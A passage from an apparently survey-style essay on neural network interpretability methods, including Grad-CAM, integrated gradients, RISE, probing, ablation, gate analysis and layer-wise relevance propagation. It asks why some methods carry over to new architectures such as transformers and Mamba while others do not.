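This case supports the access explanation unusually clearly because only one part of the architecture changed. Gradient saliency needed no adjustment, but the deconvnet, which was defined in terms of the missing part, stopped working where it depended on that part most.

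### Sharp images that hardly depend on the class

Guided backpropagation runs on more networks than the deconvnet, but its images are poor evidence about a network's decisions. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, applied guided backpropagation, the deconvnet and gradient saliency to a picture of a tabby cat and a trained VGG-16, a convolutional network. The images from the first two methods barely changed when the calculation started from a different class score, while those from gradient saliency were noisier and changed greatly.

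Nie and colleagues then proved that guided backpropagation approximately returns the input picture in a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters. This network is untrained, so the sharp image cannot show anything it learned. For any patch of the picture, the condition x > 0 keeps the filters that respond positively to the patch, and the average of those filters resembles the patch. The condition R > 0 keeps only positive weights on them, so their weighted sum resembles the patch too. The plain gradient keeps weights of both signs, which largely cancel, leaving noise. The choice of class changes only the individual weights, which matter little when there are many filters. Nie and colleagues estimated that about a thousand filters of 3 × 3 pixels would be enough for a close copy.

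In the same random network, the deconvnet produces noise unless the network has max-pooling. A switch usually points to a position where the filter responded positively, so the switches replace the missing condition x > 0. This fits the failure that Springenberg and colleagues saw, because much of the picture in a deconvnet's output came from the switches. The deconvnet's sharp images were therefore no more trustworthy on the networks it was designed for.

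### From class activation maps to Grad-CAM

A class activation map (CAM) highlights regions of a picture that count towards a particular class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, designed it for networks that end in global average pooling, a layer that reduces each feature map to a single number by averaging or adding up its values. If $f_k(p)$ is the value of map k at position p, and $w_k^c$ is the weight from map k to class c, the class activation map $M_c$ and the class score $S_c$ are

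$$M_c(p) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(p), \qquad S_c = \sum_p M_c(p).$$

The map $M_c$ therefore divides the score among positions. If two feature maps have weights 2 and −1 for "dog", a position where their values are 3 and 1 contributes 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The analyst enlarges $M_c$ to the size of the picture and displays it as a heatmap.

The division works only if a single set of weights connects the pooled maps to the classes. VGG and AlexNet, two leading networks of the time, had further layers in between. Zhou and colleagues removed those layers, added a new convolutional layer and global average pooling, and retrained the networks on 1.3 million pictures. The error rate for the network's first choice rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, though adding two more convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's error to 44.9%. The heatmaps therefore explained the altered networks,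 not the originals. Zhou and colleagues called the technique "portable", but they meant that it could serve many vision tasks.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for this surgery. Instead of reading the weights from a particular layer, they computed them from gradients. For a class score $y^c$ and feature maps $A^k$ with Z positions each,

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

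The first formula averages the effect of map k on the score over all positions. The second sums the maps, weighted by these averages, and removes negative values, leaving only evidence for the class. In a network that meets CAM's requirements, the derivative of $S_c$ with respect to $f_k(p)$ is $w_k^c$ at every position, so the average is also $w_k^c$ and Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM apart from the final ReLU. In other networks, any number of layers can lie between the maps and the score, as long as the score is differentiable.

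Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to an unaltered VGG-16, whose classification error was 30.38%, against 33.40% for the modified version that CAM needs. When they used the heatmaps to draw boxes around objects, Grad-CAM was slightly better than CAM for the network's first choice (56.51% error against 57.20%) and slightly worse for its top five (46.41% against 45.14%). Gradient saliency had errors of 61.12% and 51.46%. The extra access to feature maps therefore gave better locations than gradients taken with respect to the pixels.

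Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM on networks that write captions or answer questions about pictures, which CAM could not handle. Using gradients removed the requirement on the layers after the feature map, but $A_{ij}^k$ still has to be a feature map in which i and j correspond to a place in the picture. To add fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the heatmap by the image from guided backpropagation. Given the results of Nie and colleagues, some of that detail probably comes from the picture and has little to do with the network's decision.

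### What vision transformers require

A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector. Many versions add one more vector, the class token, which collects information from the patches through attention and is the only vector passed to the final classifier. Gradient saliency needs no adaptation, because the network still takes pixels as input and outputs class scores.

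Grad-CAM has to be changed for a vision transformer, because the patch vectors form a list instead of a map. A small vision transformer might cut a 64 × 64 picture into 256 patches and represent each by 192 numbers. An analyst could set aside the class token, arrange the 256 vectors in a 16 × 16 grid and treat each of the 192 components as a feature map. If the classifier uses only the class token, the patch vectors that leave the last layer can't affect the score, so their gradients are zero and the heatmap is blank. The analyst then has to take the vectors from an earlier point, where they can still influence the class token. These changes are small, but they add to the published definition, so this is a case of rebuilding.

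Not every transformer needs them. Swin, a hierarchical vision transformer, applies attention within small windows, merges neighbouring patches from stage to stage and averages over positions before it classifies. Its last stage produces the spatial feature map that Grad-CAM depends on, so the method transfers directly even though Swin is not convolutional. For a 64 × 64 picture, however, that map can be as coarse as 2 × 2.

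### Integrated gradients and implementation invariance

A gradient describes only small changes, so it can miss an input that clearly mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one variable,

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

In a network with a single input x, suppose the output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient saliency gives x no credit, even though changing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. This violates an axiom called sensitivity, which states that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and get different outputs, that feature must receive some credit.

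Their method, integrated gradients, collects gradients along the straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black picture, to the input x:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The integral is therefore 0.5, and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). In practice, analysts approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

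Their other basic axiom is implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same attributions. Gradients satisfy this because of the chain rule. If a network computes an output y from an input x by way of an intermediate quantity h, then

$$\frac{dy}{dx} = \frac{dy}{dh}\cdot\frac{dh}{dx},$$

so a calculation that passes through h gives the same answer as one that ignores it. Layer-wise relevance propagation replaces derivatives with differences between two points, for which this equation generally fails.

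Guided backpropagation can also break the axiom. A network that returns x and one that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) have the same output for every input. At x = −2 the gradient is 1 in both. Guided backpropagation gives 1 in the first network, which has no ReLU. It gives 0 in the other, because the ReLU(x) unit is off and the ReLU(−x) unit receives a negative signal, which the guided rule sets to zero.

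### What the axiom leaves out

Implementation invariance is the closest thing to a formal version of the access explanation. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, restate it as the requirement that attributions depend only on the mathematical mapping from inputs to outputs. A method that meets this requirement cannot refer to a network's parts, so its definition also covers any new architecture that maps pixels to scores, as long as any gradients it needs exist.

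But the axiom is stricter than portability requires. Two networks can compute the same function with different feature maps, so Grad-CAM can run on both and still give them different heatmaps. Probes and other methods that read activations fail the axiom for the same reason. The axiom also doesn't distinguish between the two lowest levels of access, since SHAP can work from queries and integrated gradients needs gradients, yet both satisfy it. Nor does satisfying the axiom show that a method is good, since a method that gave every pixel a score of zero would satisfy it too.

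Even integrated gradients requires gradients to exist along the line from the baseline to the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two inputs are equal along the entire line, so the derivatives are undefined there. Software still returns a number, which depends on the implementation. If a program computes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as 0, all the credit goes to x₂. If x₁ and x₂ swap places in the formula, all the credit goes to x₁. Exact ties are rare in real pictures, so this is a minor exception.

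The history of integrated gradients is weak evidence against the explanation that the method carried over to new architectures because its theory was good. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only one class of methods, which includes integrated gradients, satisfies a certain list of axioms, and that integrated gradients is the only member of that class that treats symmetric inputs alike. Later authors found counterexamples to both claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the claims by adding axioms, such as a rule that no input gets negative credit if moving the inputs away from the baseline never lowers the output. The formula for integrated gradients stayed the same throughout, and it ran on the same networks whether or not the claims were correct. Users may still have chosen the method because they trusted the claims, which is why the evidence is weak.

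Ease of transfer matters to people who design such methods. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, use gradients to find a mask over words or pixels such that the visible part of the input is enough to produce the network's answer and the hidden part is not. They contrast their method with ones that are laborious to implement, and write that relying only on gradients lets it run on varied architectures "without requiring additional implementational effort". Since they are describing their own method, this is better evidence of their motives than of how long the method will last.

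### Matched methods and a black-box control

Grad-CAM is a difficult case for the access explanation. It needs a spatial feature map, yet engineers still used it routinely almost ten years after its publication. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) cites recent work on semiconductor wafer defects that pairs convolutional classifiers with Grad-CAM. A method that depends on a particular structure can evidently last if that structure stays in use.

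Jia and colleagues also tested whether an explanation is more accurate when the method suits the architecture. They trained four classifiers on wafer maps, which show the working and defective chips on a wafer. Two were convolutional (ResNet18 with an added attention module, and DenseNet121), one was a Swin transformer, and one was a standard vision transformer, ViT-Tiny. They used Grad-CAM to explain the first three and attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers into one heatmap, to explain ViT-Tiny.

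As a control they applied RISE to all four. RISE is a black-box method that multiplies the picture by N random masks $M_i$, records the network's confidence $f_c$ in class c each time, and averages the masks with the confidences as weights:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_c(x \odot M_i)\, M_i.$$

Pixels that were visible when confidence was high get high scores. The study used 4,000 masks for each picture.

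To score a heatmap, they removed pixels in the heatmap's order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the network's confidence (Deletion AUC). A low value means confidence fell quickly, so the heatmap had ranked influential pixels first. They usually set removed pixels to zero, but blurred them in one check. They also ran a smaller test on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of industrial products with and without defects. The table gives results for one training run per network.

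| Network and matched method | Wafers: matched | Wafers: RISE | Wafers: matched, blurred | MVTec: matched | MVTec: RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.559 | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.681 | 0.671 | 0.938 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.700 | 0.509 | 0.709 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.693 | 0.770 | 0.656 |

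Each method's range of use matches what its access requirements would predict. RISE ran on all four networks unchanged. Grad-CAM ran on three, and gave a blank map for ViT-Tiny in the example Jia and colleagues show. They did not apply attention rollout to Swin, which has no class token and no attention across the whole image.

Accuracy is harder to interpret because the comparison on wafers changed the network and the method together. Attention rollout did much better than Grad-CAM, and averages over three training runs gave a similar gap (0.211 against 0.432 to 0.525). With RISE, the gap between networks nearly disappeared, so most of it probably came from the methods. Grad-CAM did badly on the two convolutional networks, although it should suit them well. On ResNet18, its heatmaps showed nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for every class of defect. Grad-CAM could therefore run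 without difficulty and still give a misleading picture of where the defects were.

RISE beat every matched method on wafers, but this is weak evidence that extra access brought no benefit, because the scoring favours RISE. RISE measures what happens when pixels are set to zero, and the test also sets pixels to zero. Jia and colleagues did not report RISE under blurring, where the ranking of the matched methods changed and rollout no longer ranked first among them.

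In the MVTec test, by contrast, Grad-CAM beat RISE by 0.20 to 0.47 on all three networks with spatial maps, and RISE still scored lower with finer masks. The test used one training run and 200 pictures of defective products, and RISE might have done better with other settings. If the result holds up, engineers have a reason to keep a method that depends on a network's structure even when a more portable one is available. Another reason is that Grad-CAM takes less computation. It needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass for each picture, while RISE needed 4,000 forward passes.

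## Subject–verb agreement in LSTM networks, studied at three levels of access

Grad-CAM lasted partly because engineers kept building networks with spatial feature maps. By contrast, transformers replaced LSTMs in most language models from about 2018, and a standard transformer has no forget gate. By then, researchers had studied how an LSTM language model tracks whether a subject is singular or plural, using its outputs, its activations and its gates. Two of the studies used the same trained network. If some of these analyses continued on transformers and others stopped, the research question is unlikely to be the reason, because they all shared it.

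### The agreement test

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer to it. A noun like "cabinet", which comes between subject and verb and has the opposite number, is an attractor. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used such sentences to find out whether an LSTM follows grammatical structure or just copies the number of a nearby noun. A language model reads "The keys to the cabinet" and passes if

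$$P(\text{are} \mid \text{The keys to the cabinet}) > P(\text{is} \mid \text{The keys to the cabinet}).$$

The test uses two output probabilities and nothing else, so query access is enough as long as the model returns probabilities.

Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million test cases from Wikipedia. Their LSTM language model, with 50 hidden units, chose the wrong verb form in 6.78% of them. Most sentences are easy, so this error rate is less impressive than it sounds. A network they trained on the task itself, given only the common nouns of each sentence, was wrong in 4.2%. In the hardest sentences, with several attractors, the language model did worse than chance. A far larger LSTM from Google still failed in 28.5% of sentences with one attractor.

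They also trained an LSTM directly to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural. Its error rate was 0.83% overall and 17.6% with four attractors, so they concluded that an LSTM could learn agreement but that training it to predict the next word was not enough to teach it. This second procedure requires training a new model, so it can't be used to examine a finished one. The version that compares two probabilities became more widely used.

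Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, applied the test to a transformer. BERT predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, so Goldberg gave it the whole sentence with the verb masked and compared its scores for the verb's singular and plural forms. He left out natural sentences with "is" or "are" because the words after these verbs can reveal the number of the subject. He also dropped 23,368 of 152,300 sentence pairs that Marvin and Linzen had constructed in 2018, because BERT could not predict verbs missing from its vocabulary.

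On the Wikipedia sentences, the smaller of two BERT models was right 96% to 97% of the time, whether there was one attractor or four, although Goldberg had expected a network built purely on attention to do badly. The table gives the smaller model's accuracy on some of Marvin and Linzen's pairs, beside their figures for an LSTM and for people.

| Type of sentence | LSTM | BERT Base | People |
|---|---|---|---|
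| Subject next to the verb | 94% | 100% | 96% |
| Inside a reported statement | 99% | 83% | 93% |
| Across a prepositional phrase ("the farmer near the parents smiles") | 57% | 85% | 85% |
| Across an object relative clause ("the game that the guard hates is bad") | 50% | 89% | 85% |

Goldberg warned that the columns are not strictly comparable, because BERT had more training data and had access to the words after the verb. He changed the test to fit BERT's training task and vocabulary, but its attention layers required no changes. The 2016 test can be run unmodified on a transformer that predicts the next word, such as GPT-2, so the method transfers directly to the new architecture.

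Later tests compare the probabilities of two whole sentences that differ minimally, one grammatical and one not. According to *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), Marvin and Linzen's collection has roughly 350,000 such pairs, and BLiMP, from 2020, has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 grammatical patterns. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) extends the approach to many languages. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) still uses the 2016 sentences to track how Pythia, a family of transformers, learns agreement during training. *Learning from Context* (2026) adapts the idea to diffusion language models, which produce text by removing noise. It changes "key" to "keys" in "The key near the cabinets is still here" and checks whether the model's preferred verb changes too.

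High accuracy does not show how a model gets its answers. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) raises the possibility that models rely on narrow patterns or surface cues instead of a general rule, so it tracks different sentence types separately during training. Finer test sets can rule out some mechanisms, but no test of the model's answers alone can distinguish two mechanisms that give the same answers on every sentence.

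### Probing for the subject's number

By 2018 Gulordava and colleagues had trained a larger LSTM language model, with two layers of 650 units, that handled agreement much better. It chose the right form in 81% of difficult sentences and in 74% of nonsense versions of them, where word meanings could not help. Linzen and colleagues had underestimated how much an LSTM could learn from next-word prediction, but their test did not depend on that estimate.

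In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained probes to predict the verb's number from this network's activations. When the network went on to choose the correct verb, probes on the second layer were right about 90% of the time on the hidden state (the layer's output) and 91% on the memory. When it chose the wrong verb, they were right only 62% and 65% of the time. Probes trained at one word often failed at another, so the network seemed to encode the number differently at the subject than while carrying it forward. In sentences that went wrong, the encoding was often already poor at the subject, before any attractor appeared. Using the probes to correct the activations after the subject raised the network's accuracy considerably.

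They also trained probes on the gates. These reached 86% to 87% but have no counterpart in a standard transformer. The probes on the hidden state did better and needed only a layer's output, which a transformer also has.

### What the three gates do

An LSTM updates its memory $c_t$ and its hidden state $h_t$ at each word $x_t$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f), \quad i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i), \quad o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o),\\
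\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c),\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry, so each unit has its own memory value and its own three gates. The forget gate $f_t$ scales the old memory (despite the name, a value near 1 keeps nearly everything), the input gate $i_t$ scales the new candidate $\tilde{c}_t$, and the output gate $o_t$ scales what the unit passes to the rest of the network. Contextual decomposition, a method for dividing an LSTM's output among its input words, also relies on these equations.

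Suppose a unit stores +1 after "keys", to mean plural. Its candidate value is 0 at "to" and "the", and −1, meaning singular, at the attractor "cabinet". With a forget gate of 0.98 and an input gate of 0.02 at all three words, the memory goes from 1 to 0.98, 0.96 and 0.92, so the unit still represents a plural subject. With both gates at 0.5, it goes to 0.5, 0.25 and −0.375, so the unit now represents a singular subject.

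### Gate saturation

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, measured how such gates behave in LSTMs trained on *War and Peace* and the Linux source code to predict text one character at a time. They called a gate left-saturated when its value was below 0.1 and right-saturated when it was above 0.9, and plotted the fraction of time each gate spent in each state.

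Several forget gates were right-saturated almost all the time, so their units could hold information for long stretches. No forget gate was consistently left-saturated, which would have meant that its unit consistently discarded its previous state. No output gate stayed open or shut throughout. Gates in the first layer mostly took values in between, which Karpathy and colleagues could not explain. The plots fit their finding that certain units track features of the text over long spans. One unit stayed on inside a quotation for about 230 characters.

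The threshold of 0.9 is a crude measure of memory, though. If a forget gate has a constant value $f$, half of the stored value is gone after $\ln 0.5/\ln f$ steps. That is 6.6 characters for $f = 0.9$ and 69 for $f = 0.99$, yet every gate above 0.9 counts as right-saturated.

*Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers'* (2017) used the same statistic on a GRU, a simpler gated network, and *Distributed Deep Learning Models for Wireless Signal Classification with Low-Cost Spectrum Sensors* (2017) used it on an LSTM that classifies radio signals. The method carried over easily from novels to radio signals because the networks used for both have gates.

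### Two number units and what controls them

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) looked for the units that carry a subject's number in Gulordava's network, which Giulianelli and colleagues had probed. They ablated each of the 1,300 units in turn, fixing its activation at zero and repeating the agreement test. Two units stood out. A dash in the table marks a loss of accuracy of less than 10%.

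| Test sentences | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boys greet the guy" | 100% | – | – |
| "The boys near the car greet the guy" | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| "The boy near the cars greets the guy" | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| Sentences from Linzen and colleagues | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

Unit 776 matters for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. Removing either unit reduces accuracy on the corresponding sentences to about chance when an attractor intervenes. The network still handles simple sentences after either removal. Lakretz and colleagues found ten other units that encode the number of the most recent noun, which is all a simple sentence requires.

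Lakretz and colleagues located the two units by ablation, then examined their gates to learn how they work. When a singular subject arrives, unit 988 opens its input gate and clears its old memory. Over the following words its forget gate stays near 1 and its input gate near 0, so "cars" cannot overwrite the stored number. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects. The actual traces differ from this description only in that the input gate stays slightly open for one word after the subject. The researchers speculated that this delay helps with compound nouns, where the second noun decides the number.

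To find what holds those gates in position until the verb, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression to predict from the unit activations how many phrases were open at each word. Unit 1150 had one of the largest weights in the regression, and its activity stayed high from the subject to the verb and then dropped. Its connections to the forget gates of both number units were strongly positive (8 and 11 standard deviations from the average connection), and its connections to their input gates were strongly negative (16 and 7 standard deviations). While unit 1150 is active, it therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0.

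This account is far more complete than the agreement test or the probes could give, because it covers where the network stores the number, what protects it and when the protection ends. The detailed description is of one network, but Lakretz and colleagues replicated their main findings after retraining from other random starting weights.

### What transformers kept

The particular units were the least portable part of this work, even between LSTMs with the same architecture. Retraining the same LSTM may produce another unit that stores plurals, but that unit need not be number 776. Reading the gates, however, did depend on the architecture, because a standard transformer has no forget gate.

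Ablation sets an activation to zero, which an experimenter can do in any network, with or without gates. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) ablated units in seven transformers with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, and they name Lakretz and colleagues among their predecessors. For each grammatical pattern in BLiMP, they used half of the sentence pairs to find the 1% of units in the residual stream whose activation differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then set those units to zero and tested the model on the other half.

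Removing the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for the same number of random units. The drop ranged from 0.76 points for DeepSeek to 20.91 for Gemma. Subject–verb agreement shared many of its units with other kinds of agreement, such as that between "these" and "books".

Ablation itself transferred directly, but the search for units changed. GPT-2 XL, the smallest of the seven models, has 48 layers of 1,600 residual-stream units, so removing them one at a time would take 76,800 tests, compared with 1,300 for the LSTM. Even 1% of these units is 768. The effect is also much less concentrated than in the LSTM, where one unit could determine whether the verb agreed with a plural subject despite an attractor.

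One possible reason is that a transformer need not store number in single units of the residual stream. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) found an attention head in a Gemma model that writes the subject's number along one direction of the residual stream, which can involve many units. A neuron in the same layer reads that direction and favours singular verbs when its activation is negative and plural verbs when it is positive, which is roughly what units 776 and 988 did together.

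Attention heads gave researchers new components to target. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) scaled the activations of several heads in Pythia 1B, and the resulting gains in agreement all came from sentences with distracting nouns. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) looks for a circuit, the subset of a network's components that together produce a behaviour. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses Marvin and Linzen's sentence patterns as a task for finding circuits automatically. Test sentences first used on LSTMs were thus reused with methods that, as defined, could not have run on an LSTM. When researchers moved on from the LSTM, they evidently took up new methods tied to the structure of the networks they now studied.

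### Gates in recent recurrent models

Gates came back with designs that try to avoid the cost of attention over long texts. Their state has a fixed size, so they must decide what to drop from it. The survey *Efficient Attention Mechanisms for Large Language Models* (2025) describes such input-dependent forgetting in Mamba, gated linear attention and xLSTM, a revised LSTM. In Mamba, a state-space model, the update is

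$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\, h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t,$$

where $A$ is negative and the network computes $\Delta_t$, its selection gate, from the current token. With $A = -1$, a gate of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and writes little, while a gate of 3 keeps 5% and writes a lot. One number thus does the work of an LSTM's forget and input gates, moving them in opposite directions.

In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) studied this gate in two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They showed a model a person's name, then a long phone book, and asked for that person's number. The model often failed, even though the name at the start identified the entry to remember. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

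They then copied the gate values for the ten digits of the phone number from a run with the extra word into a run without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the easier task, and copying in the other direction lowered it correspondingly. Multiplying the same gates by a constant could bring accuracy close to 100% or to zero. They used probes to trace the fault to a delay. Without the extra word, a token's activation took nearly ten layers to show clearly that its entry was the relevant one, and the gates began to reflect this only several layers later. By then the model had passed many of the layers where it needed to store the number.

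Like Lakretz and colleagues, Yarden and colleagues read the gates, changed something inside the network to test what mattered, and looked for the signal that controls the gates. They studied retrieval rather than agreement, so their work shows that gate analysis has returned, but it does not repeat the earlier study on a new architecture.

Other recent work measures how long gates retain information. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) computes the half-life of each state channel in single-layer models that copy text badly. In two designs with a separate decay for every channel, 30.7% and 43.7% of channels lost half their content in less than one token. The paper attributes the poor copying to channels that never learned to retain anything, a diagnosis it could not have made from overall accuracy. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) finds that, of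 15 identically built heads, six have half-lives of 1 to 3 tokens and nine have half-lives of 5 to 322. It does not establish whether the model uses the slow heads for long-range prediction, which would require an ablation.

*Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) reports the statistic closest to that of Karpathy and colleagues. Its model passes text through the same block six times, with a gate that controls how much each pass changes the residual stream. The share of gate values above 0.95 rises from 19.7% on the first pass to 28.8% on the last, and almost none fall below 0.05. Both statistics use the same idea of saturation, but this one counts gate values at each pass instead of following each gate over time.

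Gate analysis in language modelling therefore stopped where gates disappeared and resumed where designers put them back. The access explanation has to allow for such revivals, because a method tied to a particular structure goes out of use for good only if designers stop building that structure. This revival also counts against the idea that researchers dropped gate readings because they had found them uninformative.

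How much of the old method became usable again varies by architecture. The thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 only suit gates with values between 0 and 1. Mamba's $\Delta_t$ can exceed 1, so an analyst first has to convert it into the retained share $e^{\Delta_t A}$. The exponential input gate in *xLSTM* (2024) can also exceed 1, so the method needs some adapting there too. Cautions about the old method still apply. *The RNN Homunculus* (2026), which traces forget gates in an LSTM, points out that a high average forget-gate value does not prove that the network preserves its state, because the input gate may be overwriting it at the same time.

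## Relevance propagation and attention maps, rebuilt for each architecture

Two other methods tied to a particular structure carried over to new architectures because researchers rebuilt them, whereas gate readings became usable again only when gates returned. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) began with image classifiers in 2015, and researchers have since derived versions for LSTMs, transformers and Mamba. Attention maps depend on a transformer's attention heads, but researchers have built a counterpart for Mamba, which has none. These two methods are the strongest counterexamples to the claim that methods tied to a structure disappear with it.

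### Dividing a score among the inputs

As LRP passes the output score backward, every unit and input receives a share, called its relevance. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, required relevance to add up to the same total in every layer. This property is conservation:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}.$$

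Under their basic rule, each input to a unit gets relevance in proportion to what it contributed to the unit's sum. If input $x_i$ reaches unit j through weight $w_{ij}$, its contribution is $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ and its share is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

If a unit has inputs 1 and 2, weights 3 and −1, no bias, and a relevance of 1, its inputs contribute 3 and −2. These contributions sum to 1, so the inputs receive relevances of 3 and −2. The negative relevance means the second input lowered the output.

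The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the second weight is −1.45, the contributions are 3 and −2.9, and the shares jump to 30 and −29. Bach and colleagues proposed a version that adds a small constant to the size of the denominator to keep the shares bounded. The constant and the biases both absorb some relevance, so conservation is approximate in practice.

Conservation alone does not determine the shares. In the example, relevances of 0.6 and 0.4 would also add up to 1, but they would present the second input as evidence for the output. Bach and colleagues discussed a similar case, and defined LRP as a set of constraints that several formulas can satisfy. Defined so loosely, LRP applies to any classifier that works in layers, including some that are not neural networks. But nobody can compute a relevance score from the constraints alone. The published formulas apply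 directly to units that add up separate contributions and then apply a function to the sum,

$$x_j = g_j\Big(\sum_i h_{ij}(x_i)\Big).$$

Convolutions and common kinds of pooling have this form. For some normalisation layers, Bach and colleagues could suggest only an approximation. Even convolutional networks needed further work later. For example, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) addresses a design in which some connections skip layers.

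### Products in LSTMs

An LSTM multiplies gates by other values, and the basic rule doesn't cover how to divide relevance between the factors of a product. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, added a rule that gives all the relevance to the source value, which the gate multiplies, and none to the gate. They reasoned that the gate has already had its effect, because it determined how large the product was and therefore how much relevance the product received from above.

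They were filling a gap in the method and did not measure a break in conservation, but a gradient calculation shows how one could occur. Suppose the gate is 0.5 and the source is 4, so their product is 2. Multiplying each factor by the product's derivative with respect to it gives 2 for the gate and 2 for the source, which total 4, twice the product. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) cites evidence from 2017 that LRP works poorly on LSTMs when gates take part in the backward pass, and likewise treats gates as weights.

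Arras and colleagues tested their rule on an LSTM that rated the sentiment of film reviews. They deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences and measured the change in accuracy. In sentences the network had classified correctly, deleting the words with the highest LRP relevance reduced accuracy more than deleting random words or those with the largest squared gradients. In sentences it had misclassified, deleting the words with the lowest LRP relevance corrected the most answers, and the gradient method did worse than random deletion. This comparison favours LRP, because squared gradients are never negative and so can't identify words as evidence against a class. A variant of LRP with full conservation did slightly worse than the standard version, which lets biases absorb some relevance.

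Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch and colleagues introduced for LSTMs in 2018, deals with the same products differently. The analyst chooses a phrase, and the method splits every activation into a part β that comes from the phrase and a part γ that comes from everything else. Where a gate multiplies a candidate value, the method multiplies out the parts:

$$(\beta_i + \gamma_i)(\beta_c + \gamma_c) = \beta_i\beta_c + (\beta_i\gamma_c + \gamma_i\beta_c + \gamma_i\gamma_c).$$

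Ignoring biases, the first term is credited to the phrase and the bracketed terms to the rest. Suppose the gate is 0.5 + 0.3 and the candidate is 0.6 + 0.4, with the phrase's part first in each sum. Their product is 0.8, and the phrase is credited with 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of it. The nonlinear functions need an extra rule because the tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs. For these, the method averages each part's effect over the different orders in which the parts could be added. At the output, a phrase such as "not good" gets its own score, which can differ from the sum of the scores for "not" and "good".

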